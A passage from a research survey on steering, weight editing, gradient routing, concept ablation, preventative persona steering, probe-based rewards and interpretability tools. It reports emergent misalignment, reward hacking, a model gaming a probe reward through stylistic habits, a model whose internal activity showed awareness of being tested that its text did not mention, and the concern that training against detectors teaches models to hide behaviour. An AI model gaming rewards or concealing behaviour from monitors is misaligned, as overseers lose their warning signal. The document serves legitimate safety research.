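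Steering along the curve moved the most probable answer from day to day in order, while steering along the straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours and sometimes made unrelated words more probable than any single day. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, curved paths kept the model's probabilities about 2.8 times closer than straight ones did to those it produces without steering.

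They then worked backwards, searching for activity that would make the model's answers change in the natural order. The resulting paths followed the curve much more closely than a straight line did, which supports the view that the model uses this shape rather than just having it.

The curve matters less to someone who only wants to change Tuesday to Friday, since both paths end at the same place. It is more useful for reaching values in between, such as a particular age. Fitting the curve requires examples of each value and a known order or layout. The researchers extended the method to a two-dimensional grid and to a small model that predicts video frames, but it is unclear what curve would fit a concept such as deception.

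### What remains after the change

Weight edits change what the network has stored, so they affect its representations of all later inputs processed with the changed weights, while activation steering changes only a computation in progress.

| Method | What it changes | Stored in the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule rewriting, ROME, MEMIT, UltraEdit | Existing weights | Yes |
| MetaSteer | Small trained additions to the weights | Yes, but removable |
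| Steering vectors, autoencoder features, curved steering | Activity while the model runs | No |
| New facts in the prompt, retrieval | The input | No |

The same steering operation can be done as activation steering or as a weight edit. If a layer computes *h* = *Wx*, software can project *s* out of *h* each time the model runs, or someone can replace *W* once with (*I* − *ss*ᵀ)*W*, where *I* is the identity matrix. Both give the same result. Gaintseva and colleagues recommend the replacement where possible because it adds no computation when the model runs. However, undoing it requires a saved copy of the old weights.

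Undoing a single ROME edit is also easy if someone saved the matrix it added, because subtracting that matrix restores the old weights. After a long sequence of edits, the effect of subtracting one edit's matrix is less clear, because the editor calculated each later change for a network that already contained the earlier ones.

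## Choosing what a network learns during training

Weight edits and steering vectors change a network after it has learned something unwanted. Researchers can also intervene during training to try to select which properties of the data the network learns.

### What one text teaches

The company Goodfire, which studies the internals of neural networks, calls this aim *intentional design*. Its February 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, uses the example of a text that works through simple arithmetic in pirate speech. A language model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate all the time. Ordinary training gives developers no way to keep one change without the other.

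Goodfire's first step is to split the gradient into labelled parts. It uses a sparse autoencoder, in which each feature has a direction in the model's activity *h*, and calculates for each feature

contribution = average over all tokens of [activation × (direction · gradient)]

The gradient here shows how fast the loss would change if *h* changed. Suppose *h* has two numbers and the gradient at one token is (−0.2, −0.3):

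| Feature | Activation | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2 | (1, 0) | 2 × (−0.2) = −0.4 |
| Pirate speech | 3 | (0, 1) | 3 × (−0.3) = −0.9 |

A negative contribution means that strengthening the feature would lower the loss, so training tends to strengthen it. SHIFT uses almost the same calculation to find the features that influence a trained classifier. Goodfire's pirate text also strengthened features for encouraging language and for phrases that begin with "So", which have little to do with arithmetic.

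A person could then write "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate", and software would find the matching features by their automatically generated labels. Goodfire also suggests that a language model could use a set of written principles to select what the network should learn from each example, so people would choose only the principles. Goodfire argues that this is compatible with Sutton's lesson because it guides learning with more computation instead of building in human rules.

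### Why deleting the pirate direction fails

Goodfire reports that removing the pirate direction from every gradient before updating the weights eventually fails because the model learns another way to express the style.

A small example shows why. Suppose two features make the word "arr" more likely, pirate speech (*a*) and old-fashioned English (*b*):

score for "arr" = 2*a* + *b*

Suppose a model's score for using "arr" is 2*a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* both start at 0, and the training texts raise the score to 4. Ordinary gradient descent raises *a* twice as fast as *b*, so it ends with *a* = 1.6 and *b* = 0.8. If software deletes the *a* part of every gradient, *a* stays at 0, but *b* rises to 4 and the model uses "arr" just as often. Learning then takes five times as long, so a short test could make the deletion look successful.

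Training on the texts still rewards pirate speech, and the deletion removes only one way of producing it, so the network can learn another. Goodfire's essay claims that other algorithms avoid this problem, but it doesn't describe one in detail or give results for the pirate example. It names gradient routing, concept ablation fine-tuning and preventative steering among its inspirations.

### Gradient routing

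Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let a network learn everything in the data but control where it learns it. A user gives each training example, or each token, a mask for certain units. The network makes its prediction as usual. When the gradient travels back through the network, software multiplies it at those units by the mask:

routed gradient = mask × gradient

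For a pirate word, the mask (0, 1) changes the gradient from (−0.2, −0.3) to (0, −0.3), so nothing passes back through the first unit and the second unit receives its full gradient. If the software applies this mask to every pirate word, someone can delete the second unit after training and, ideally, the network will still be able to do arithmetic.

People chose the concepts in these experiments, using labels or short lists of words. In the simplest test, the researchers trained a network to compress handwritten digits into 32 numbers, routing the digits 0–4 to one half of those numbers and 5–9 to the other. A separate decoder trained only on the second half could reconstruct 5–9, but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

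The routed region can also learn more than the user labelled. In a language model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one position in the model's activity. After training, the words most closely aligned with that position included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". The researchers call this *absorption*. Once a region has learned something from labelled examples, it also helps with related unlabelled ones, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn.

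Absorption is useful when labels are incomplete. In one test, the researchers tried to remove a small model's ability to predict children's stories about forests. When they had labelled only some of these stories, routing and deletion worked better than training a new model on data that excluded the labelled stories. However, routing and deletion also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and this effect grew as more data was routed.

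The largest model had 700 million weights. The researchers routed 20 words related to virology to a small region, deleted the region, and then briefly retrained the model on ordinary text. They also retrained it on two virology texts to see how easily the knowledge would return.

| Increase in loss | Virology text | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| After deletion | 1.69 | 1.94 |
| After both rounds of retraining | 0.18 | 0.03 |

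Deletion alone harmed the model's performance on ordinary text even more than on virology text. The model became selectively worse on virology text only after retraining. This difference was almost as large when the researchers excluded the 20 routed words from the measurement, so the effect was not limited to those words.

Cloud and colleagues also tried routing in *reinforcement learning*, in which a program acts, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Their program moved around a small grid containing a diamond and a ghost. It was supposed to reach the diamond, but the reward differed between the two only in some episodes. Ordinary training produced a program that avoided ghosts in those episodes and sought nearby ghosts in the others. With routing, the program learned the two behaviours in separate modules, and the researchers used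 only the diamond module. Routing with labels for 5% of the squares matched what other methods achieved with about 30%.

The results depend heavily on which data the user routes, where they route it and how strongly. Routing whole examples would also suit the bird classifier poorly, because if its owner sent every photograph with a feeder to a spare group of units, those units would probably learn the jay's plumage as well. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Hu, Ward and colleagues later applied the method to *reward hacking*, in which a model cheats at a task instead of solving it as intended.

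### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Cloud and colleagues trained their networks from scratch. Other methods start with a trained language model and control what it learns during further training, called fine-tuning. Much of this work responds to *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They fine-tuned a model only to write insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

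Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), introduced by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, projects chosen directions out of the model's activations at every training step. Run-time steering can use the same operation, but CAFT applies it only during fine-tuning. The model can't use a removed direction at that layer to predict the training texts, so strengthening it there wouldn't improve those predictions.

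The model could still learn the concept in another form, as with pirate speech. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a post by one of CAFT's developers, explains that this may not happen because gradient descent generally finds the solution that is easiest to learn. A model can't predict pirate texts well without learning pirate speech, but it can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious in general. For insecure code, CAFT therefore only has to make general malice harder to learn than the narrow behavior. The post's author says CAFT works "somewhat".

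According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models, with 24 and 32 billion weights. Automated search found the candidate features and people interpreted them for each model, so every new model needs its own autoencoder and more human work. The paper notes that nobody has tested CAFT across the range of models it studied, which had 4 to 671 billion weights. It proposes stopping fine-tuning early instead, which requires no access to the model's internals.

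### Supplying an unwanted trait so that the weights need not learn it

*Preventative steering*, which Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds the unwanted direction during training instead of removing it. The direction, *e*, is a *persona vector*, a steering vector for a character trait. During fine-tuning, software replaces *h* with *h* + α*e*. Suppose a trait starts at strength 0, and the model would predict the training texts best at strength 4. Ordinary training would raise the trait to about 4. If the software adds 3, training raises the strength produced by the weights only to 1, and the trait stays at 1 when the software stops adding the vector. If the software adds 5, training lowers the strength produced by the weights to −1, which is below where it started.

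A person chooses the trait, and models do most of the remaining work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can extract the vector from a written description of the trait. For an "evil" vector, the software prompts the model to answer the same questions once as an evil assistant and once as a helpful one, and a language model checks that the answers fit those roles.

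*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four datasets containing insecure code or harmful advice. The table shows how often a model with 7 billion weights gave coherent but harmful answers to general questions. The method in the last row doesn't use the model's internals. It mixes in 5% ordinary examples, which software selects because deliberately misaligned models assign them lower probability than an aligned model does.

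| Safeguard during fine-tuning | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 25.3% | 19.8% | 26.3% |
| Preventative steering | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Selected ordinary examples | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.3% |

Preventative steering reduced emergent misalignment by 96.6% on average, and the selected examples reduced it by 94.3%. Each figure comes from a single run. Steering also prevented some of the narrow learning that the data were meant to produce, such as harmful answers to legal questions, which fell from 22.7% to 3.9%. Although those answers are undesirable, the drop suggests that steering can block learning of a task that resembles the unwanted trait. Steering did not block learning on an unrelated task, answering questions in Faroese, where accuracy rose from 41.6% to 48.8%.

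Preventative steering failed in reinforcement learning. A small model improved from 66% to 91% on maths problems with ordinary training, but stayed at 66% with weak steering and fell to 38% with strong steering, possibly because in reinforcement learning the steered model also writes the answers it learns from. Mixing in ordinary examples did not cause this loss.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) found weaker effects on other traits, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (made-up facts). Fine-tuning on texts with these traits raised three models' trait scores to 89–100%. With the strongest steering, the scores still ranged from 28% to 95%. The fine-tuning texts taught the trait directly, like the pirate texts, whereas Kaczér and colleagues measured a side effect of narrower data. This may explain much of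 the difference, although the two studies also used different traits and steering settings.

Steering against hallucination affected the models' refusals of harmful requests more than it affected hallucination. On one test, the share of harmful requests that got past refusals fell by 39 to 85 percentage points. The hallucination texts had probably weakened refusals, so steering may mostly have limited that damage. On the same test, steering against sycophancy slightly weakened one model's refusals, raising the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 8.2% to 11.9%. General knowledge scores barely changed, so a test of ability alone would have missed these effects. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once.

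A low average rate of misalignment can also hide problems in particular contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined mixing in harmless data, fine-tuning on good answers afterwards, and *inoculation prompting*, which instructs a model to misbehave during training so that it doesn't learn to misbehave without the instruction. All three could produce models that behaved well on standard questions but badly in contexts resembling the unsafe training data. *ContextLift* (2026) treats this as a spurious correlation, for which the standard remedy is adding examples that pair the same context with good answers. Preventative steering follows the same logic as inoculation prompting, so it might have the same weakness, but *Conditional misalignment* did not test it.

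### A hallucination probe as a reward

Goodfire's first published test of intentional design used probes to provide rewards. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried to make Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google language model with 12 billion weights, hallucinate less. Checking facts takes a lot of computation, so they had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check a limited set of answers using web search. They trained probes to predict Gemini's judgements from Gemma's activity, then used them in four steps:

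1. One probe finds factual claims in Gemma's answer, and another estimates whether each is false.
2. If a claim seems false, software prompts Gemma to keep it, retract it or correct it.
3. Another probe scores the retraction or correction. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings of how readable and relevant the response is.
4. Reinforcement learning makes responses with high rewards more likely.

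The researchers chose hallucination as the concept, while Gemini supplied the labels. People audited the labels but didn't produce them.

In step 3, the probe reads the activity of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as that copy processes the new response. The probe doesn't read the version in training, so that version can raise its reward only by writing different text.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, so if the original model would make 100 false claims, 42 would remain. Of the 58 removed, training by itself prevented 10. Inserting corrections into an answer dealt with 13 directly and prevented another 35 in the text that followed. The 58% reduction also depends on generating 32 responses to each suspect claim and using the probes to select one.

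Much of the benefit didn't require the new training. The original Gemma, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, achieved a reduction of roughly 31%. Goodfire's accompanying blog post, *Features as Rewards*, reports that the effect of corrections on later text was 24.9% without training.

The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so its improvement did not come just from making fewer claims. Most benchmark scores changed by no more than a point, but the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini would have cost $344,000. Gemini also graded the final answers, so any consistent mistake it made could have affected both the training and the test.

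### Other tests of probe rewards

*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses a probe on a frozen model to train a program that writes practice tasks for other models. A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness as a reward. A probe could classify tasks well in testing but give nearly the same score to everything the program wrote, which left the program almost nothing to learn from.

In a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a model with 500 million weights on number puzzles. A probe could tell right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.98. Using the probe only to choose among 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%, but using it as the training reward lowered accuracy by 22 to 25 percentage points, because the model adopted stylistic habits that the probe associated with correct answers.

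This probe read the activity of the model in training, not of a frozen copy, but freezing might not have prevented the failure because a frozen copy would have processed the same text. Multiplying the probe's score by an exact check of the answer prevented the collapse but did not significantly improve accuracy. Most behaviours that developers would want a probe to judge also have no exact check.

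### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

Critics think tools that read a model's internals should be used only to check whether it is safe, not to train it. Steven Byrnes (2026) quotes two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. Mowshowitz calls training with such tools "the Most Forbidden Technique". Both argue that training against a detector can reward a model for hiding unwanted behaviour as well as for stopping it. Developers could then lose their warning signal when they most need it.

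Goodfire accepts that simple versions of probe training have this problem, and its first answer is the frozen probe. The scoring probes worked equally well on the trained Gemma's activity, which suggests that training had not changed the representations they use. However, the comparison used a single run and covered only hallucinations, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change with more training.

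Goodfire also proposes using different tools for training and testing. Training needs fast tools, such as sparse autoencoders, while testing before release could use slower, more thorough ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model's internals. This would help only if the two sets of tools didn't fail in the same way. Goodfire concedes that today's most successful tools share assumptions about how networks represent concepts, and describes the proposed solutions as hypothetical. In the introduction to *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with two of Goodfire's founders on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host reports that the founders consider the techniques immature and probably unsuitable for the most advanced models today.

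*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends the research without endorsing its use in such models. It argues that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and that only experiments can show whether internal signals are more fragile than other training signals. The author worries more about repeatedly retraining a probe during training than about using a fixed one, because retraining might eventually make the concept hard for any probe to read. The author also doubts that existing tools are reliable enough to serve as a final check.

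One commenter on the post objects that they expect developers to adopt any useful method unless somebody first proves that it hides problems. The commenter thinks developers should wait for proof that it doesn't. Another suspects that using a probe as a reward could disable more probes than sending gradients directly through one. The author finds rewards less worrying and wants experiments to settle the question.

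Byrnes agrees with the critics about language models, and thinks the straightforward version of the method is almost certainly a bad idea. He defends a different design, based on the human brain. People can feel distress when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, so he argues that the brain's reward system must respond to some of the brain's internal beliefs. In his account, this reward changes what a person wants but doesn't directly alter the beliefs it depends on, because beliefs change mainly through prediction errors.

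In a February 2026 correction, Byrnes wrote that rewards can still reinforce a plan that escapes detection if that plan already exists. He considers the design worth studying but doesn't claim that it would make an AI system safe.

Language models have no such division between beliefs and desires. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests using gradient routing to create one, by letting rewards from a probe update only the parameters responsible for desires. The commenter adds that it is unclear whether such parameters exist, or how to create them without making the model less capable.

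## Tools in which people and automated agents work on features together

Goodfire's plan to find the pirate-speech features by their labels works only if the labels are right. The website Neuronpedia lets people and software check such labels together.

### Following one feature

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia as an open-source platform for exploring and steering models. In October 2026 it listed 40 models, including a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and Pythia-70M, on which Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT. Its search covered 50 million features and other directions, too many for people to name by hand, so language models have to write most of the labels. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also lists 8.6 million individual neurons in ten models.

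Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* demonstrates its tests on a feature for measurement. Such a feature goes through five steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder finds it, and the site gives it an identification number and its own page.
2. A language model receives the texts that activate the feature most and writes a label, such as "measurements".
3. A person reads the same texts and then types new ones, for example "three litres of milk" and "three wishes", to see which words activate the feature. They can vote on the label or add their own.
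4. The person amplifies or suppresses the feature while the model writes, and sees what changes.
5. The person saves the feature to a list, comments on it or shares a link. Other people and programs can then use the page.

The record influences a representation only when someone acts on it, for example by switching features off as in SHIFT.

### How software scores its own labels

A common way to score a label is to measure how well a second language model can use it to predict where the feature will activate in new texts. In a simple version, the second model sees ten passages and picks those that should activate the feature.

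Suppose a feature responds to all measurements. Five of the ten passages activate it, two with lengths and three with weights or volumes. The score depends on the other five:

| Label | Correct, if the other passages contain no numbers | Correct, if they contain dates and prices |
|---|---|---|
| "Lengths" | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| "Numbers" | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| "Measurements" | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

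The overly broad label "numbers" gets a perfect score when the passages are easy. A label can also be too narrow if the language model that wrote it saw only the strongest activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo et al., 2025) therefore gives guidelines for writing labels that hold for a wider range of texts. It also introduces an intervention score, which measures whether the effect of changing a feature makes sense. This score can explain features that other scores miss, and it addresses the problem that a feature's label may not describe what happens when someone amplifies the feature.

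Automatic labels are cheap to produce. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source AI tools, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. It also found that the labels were similar to human-written ones.

Automatic labels can still be useless for an unusual model. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe adding a small OpenAI model trained only on Python code. The standard labeller produced descriptions such as "snippets of code", which fit almost everything the model processes. The developers wrote a labeller for Python, which gave more specific labels such as "for loop and its iterable". They also removed unfamiliar words from the example programs, because these had made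 the strongest activations impossible to interpret. The labelling was still automatic, but people had to notice that the first labels were uninformative and work out why.

A plausible label doesn't guarantee that the network has learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. The paper compares this to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon. Standard software found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotional scenes because it had made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

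A database of 50 million features makes this kind of mistake easy. If one feature in 100,000 passed a test for "deception" by chance, a search would return 500 such features. Researchers can guard against this by running the same search on an untrained network, or by testing the chosen feature on texts not used in the search.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) summarises recent work by Goodfire, which argues that single neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. In that work, automatic explanations predicted the neurons' behaviour, and removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. If this holds widely, people may be able to label and work with many of a model's own units instead of a separate autoencoder's features.

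### Testing a chain of features

A single feature rarely explains a whole answer. Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have linked Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin, or linked Dallas to Austin directly. *Circuit tracing* helps distinguish these two possibilities. Software draws an *attribution graph*, in which the nodes are mainly active features and the links show estimates of how much each one contributes to the others and to the answer.

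Neuronpedia produces such a graph a few seconds after a user types a prompt, and users had made almost 5,000 early on. The user then groups related features into a *supernode*. For example, several features about Texas become one node named "Texas". Neuronpedia later let users steer these groups to test their explanations. If "Texas" is a step toward the answer, suppressing it should make "Austin" less likely.

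Suppression alone is fairly weak evidence, because strong enough steering can damage any answer. A better test would be to replace the Texas features with California features and check whether the answer changes to "Sacramento". If the model linked Dallas directly to Austin, this replacement would not be expected to produce that change.

Grouping the features takes judgement, so two people may do it differently. The forum post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* proposes running additional prompts, recording which features each one activates, and grouping features by fixed thresholds. This makes the grouping repeatable, though someone still has to choose the thresholds.

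### Reading activity as sentences

A feature's label summarises its behaviour over many texts, but some newer tools describe a model's activity at one moment. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn the activity *h* into a written description, and the other to turn that description back into numbers, *ĥ*. Reinforcement learning trains both to reduce the difference between *h* and *ĥ*. A sparse autoencoder has a similar objective but represents the activity as a list of features instead of sentences.

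This objective doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the two copies could settle on wording that helps reconstruction but misleads a human reader. But the descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases in which the model's activity indicated that it was being tested, although its text did not mention this. The researchers checked these cases with other methods. Automated agents with access to the descriptions also did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

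Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, warn that a fluent description of a model's activity may reflect familiar word associations more than the activity itself. Their method, Concept Lens, proposes concepts and scores them in separate steps. For a question whose answer is "event horizon", an older method could read only the word "black" from the model's activity. Concept Lens uses clues like this to propose phrases such as "black hole", then computes a representation for each phrase and compares it with the original activity.

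On 2,400 questions with a hidden intermediate concept, the better version of Concept Lens ranked the right concept in the top ten 54.5% of the time on average, compared with 21.7% for an earlier method. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, the figure rose to between 80.2% and 98.8%, depending on the model and version, so the main difficulty was proposing the concept. A person who suspects that a particular concept is involved could perhaps help by suggesting it, but the researchers took the missing concepts from the answer key.

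Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has moved towards tools like these. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the company's interpretability team used to focus on explaining networks completely and now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining networks completely has proved difficult, while translating their activity into text is going better. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that do this, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Lindsey writes that these tools are becoming more important because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people learn less from reading what it writes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change of direction in *A Pragmatic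 Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

### What people achieve with controls

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Yida Chen, Aoyu Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a dashboard that lets users see and change how a chatbot represents them. Probes estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the chatbot's internal activity, and the dashboard displays these estimates beside the conversation. If the user changes an estimate, software steers the chatbot's activity towards the new value. For example, a woman whom the chatbot represents as a man can correct this without mentioning her gender in the conversation.

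In the user study, 19 people tried the chatbot without a dashboard, with a dashboard they could only read, and with one they could change. They valued seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers, and being able to change the dashboard made them feel more in control. These results concern people's experience and don't establish that the chatbot's answers became more accurate or useful.

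Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, measured accuracy as well. Their system, CoExplain, represents a small neural network as a decision tree, a flowchart of rules that a person can rewrite. Software then turns the new rules back into a network. Take the rule "age at least 40 and at least 45 working hours a week". One unit gives a value *p* near 1 if the first condition is true, another gives *q* for the second, and a third combines them:

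*p* and *q* = max(0, *p* + *q* − 1)

If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.8, the result is 0.7, but if *q* falls to 0.1, the result is 0. Gradient descent can then adjust the thresholds, here 40 and 45, or the whole set of rules. Users decide how closely the revised rules must follow the ones they wrote.

The study had 43 participants from a university. Fifteen could only read the rules of a trained model, 14 could edit rules by themselves, and 14 could edit them with suggestions from CoExplain. All three groups worked on predicting income, house prices and heart disease, using four or five columns of data for each.

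| Measure | Read only | Edit alone | Edit with CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy at predicting the model's output: income | 66.6% | 80.6% | 81.4% |
| Same, house prices | 61.6% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| Same, heart disease | 60.5% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| Model's accuracy on the data that first trained it | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Model's accuracy on data matching the participants' guidelines | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
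| Editing time | | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

The first three rows show how well people predicted the model in each trial before looking at its rules. Chen and colleagues conclude that editing improves understanding, but the groups predicted different models. People who edited predicted a model based on rules they had just written, while the readers predicted one that the researchers had deliberately trained on data that conflicted with the guidelines everyone received. The study therefore doesn't show whether editing helped people understand a model better or gave them a model that was easier to understand.

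The guidelines also influenced the accuracy results because they included a ready-made decision tree as a starting point. People who edited therefore began close to the target, while the readers could not change their model. Even so, the overall difference between the groups in the fifth row was not statistically significant. The 14 people who edited alone also appear to be the participants in an earlier design study, which would mean that not everyone was assigned at random.

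The comparison between the two editing groups is more informative. With CoExplain's help, participants took less than half the time to edit and lost about half as much accuracy on the original data as those who edited alone. They accepted about 90% of its suggestions, which could mean that the suggestions were good or that people deferred to them. After the software had repeatedly rejected age as a factor, one participant decided that "maybe I should just follow the AI and see".

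Chen and colleagues also estimated that a person would have to spend about 16 minutes labeling 148 patients to improve the heart-disease model as much as a few minutes of editing did. But the correct labels came from the same decision tree that participants had received, which gave editing a considerable advantage. The networks had only about 150 units, and their inputs already had names. Extending the method to photographs would first require named concepts such as "yellow beak".

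### Agents that run the experiments

Software can also carry out most of the investigation itself. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) introduced MAIA, a language model that can process images and use tools to study another network. To explain a unit that seems to detect jays, MAIA could find the photographs that activate it most. If these show jays at feeders, MAIA could generate separate images of a jay and a feeder and compare the unit's responses. It then revises its explanation and plans the next test.

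MAIA's descriptions of units in vision models predicted the units' behaviour about as well as descriptions by human experts. It could also pick out units that responded to an animal instead of its background, which made a classifier less dependent on misleading backgrounds. But MAIA sometimes confirmed its first guess when the evidence didn't support it, so people still had to check its conclusions.

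By 2026, researchers could give such work to general-purpose agents. Lin and colleagues report that Chanin had Claude autonomously try to improve sparse autoencoders, testing each version on artificial activity made from 16,000 known features. Because the features are known, the test gives each version an exact score, much as Fishtest does for Stockfish. Another project gives agents instructions for repeating published interpretability experiments on new models. Its first result was a draft replication on six models, and Lin and colleagues want to compare such replications with human ones.

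In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose *agentic interpretability*, in which a language model converses with a person to help them understand the model itself. The model keeps track of what the person already knows and adapts its explanations, as a teacher would. Someone studying a bird classifier's features might learn a distinction between species that no existing label describes.

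The proposal assumes that the model cooperates, and Kim and colleagues consider it less suitable for high-stakes cases where the model may be deceptive. The method is also hard to evaluate because the person's questions and answers are part of it, and a simulated user might learn from explanations that would confuse a real person.

Agents have done better than people at some research on changing models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

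When a failure can be measured reliably, people may contribute more by choosing what to measure than by proposing corrections. An agent could search for ways to make a bird classifier ignore feeders, but people first have to decide that relying on feeders is a failure and collect photographs that reveal it. They also have to check that the agent's solution hasn't made the classifier rely on garden fences instead.

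The experiment compared agents' methods with people's ideas but did not test people and agents building features together. To find out what people add, researchers would have to give the same features to agents alone and to agents working with people.
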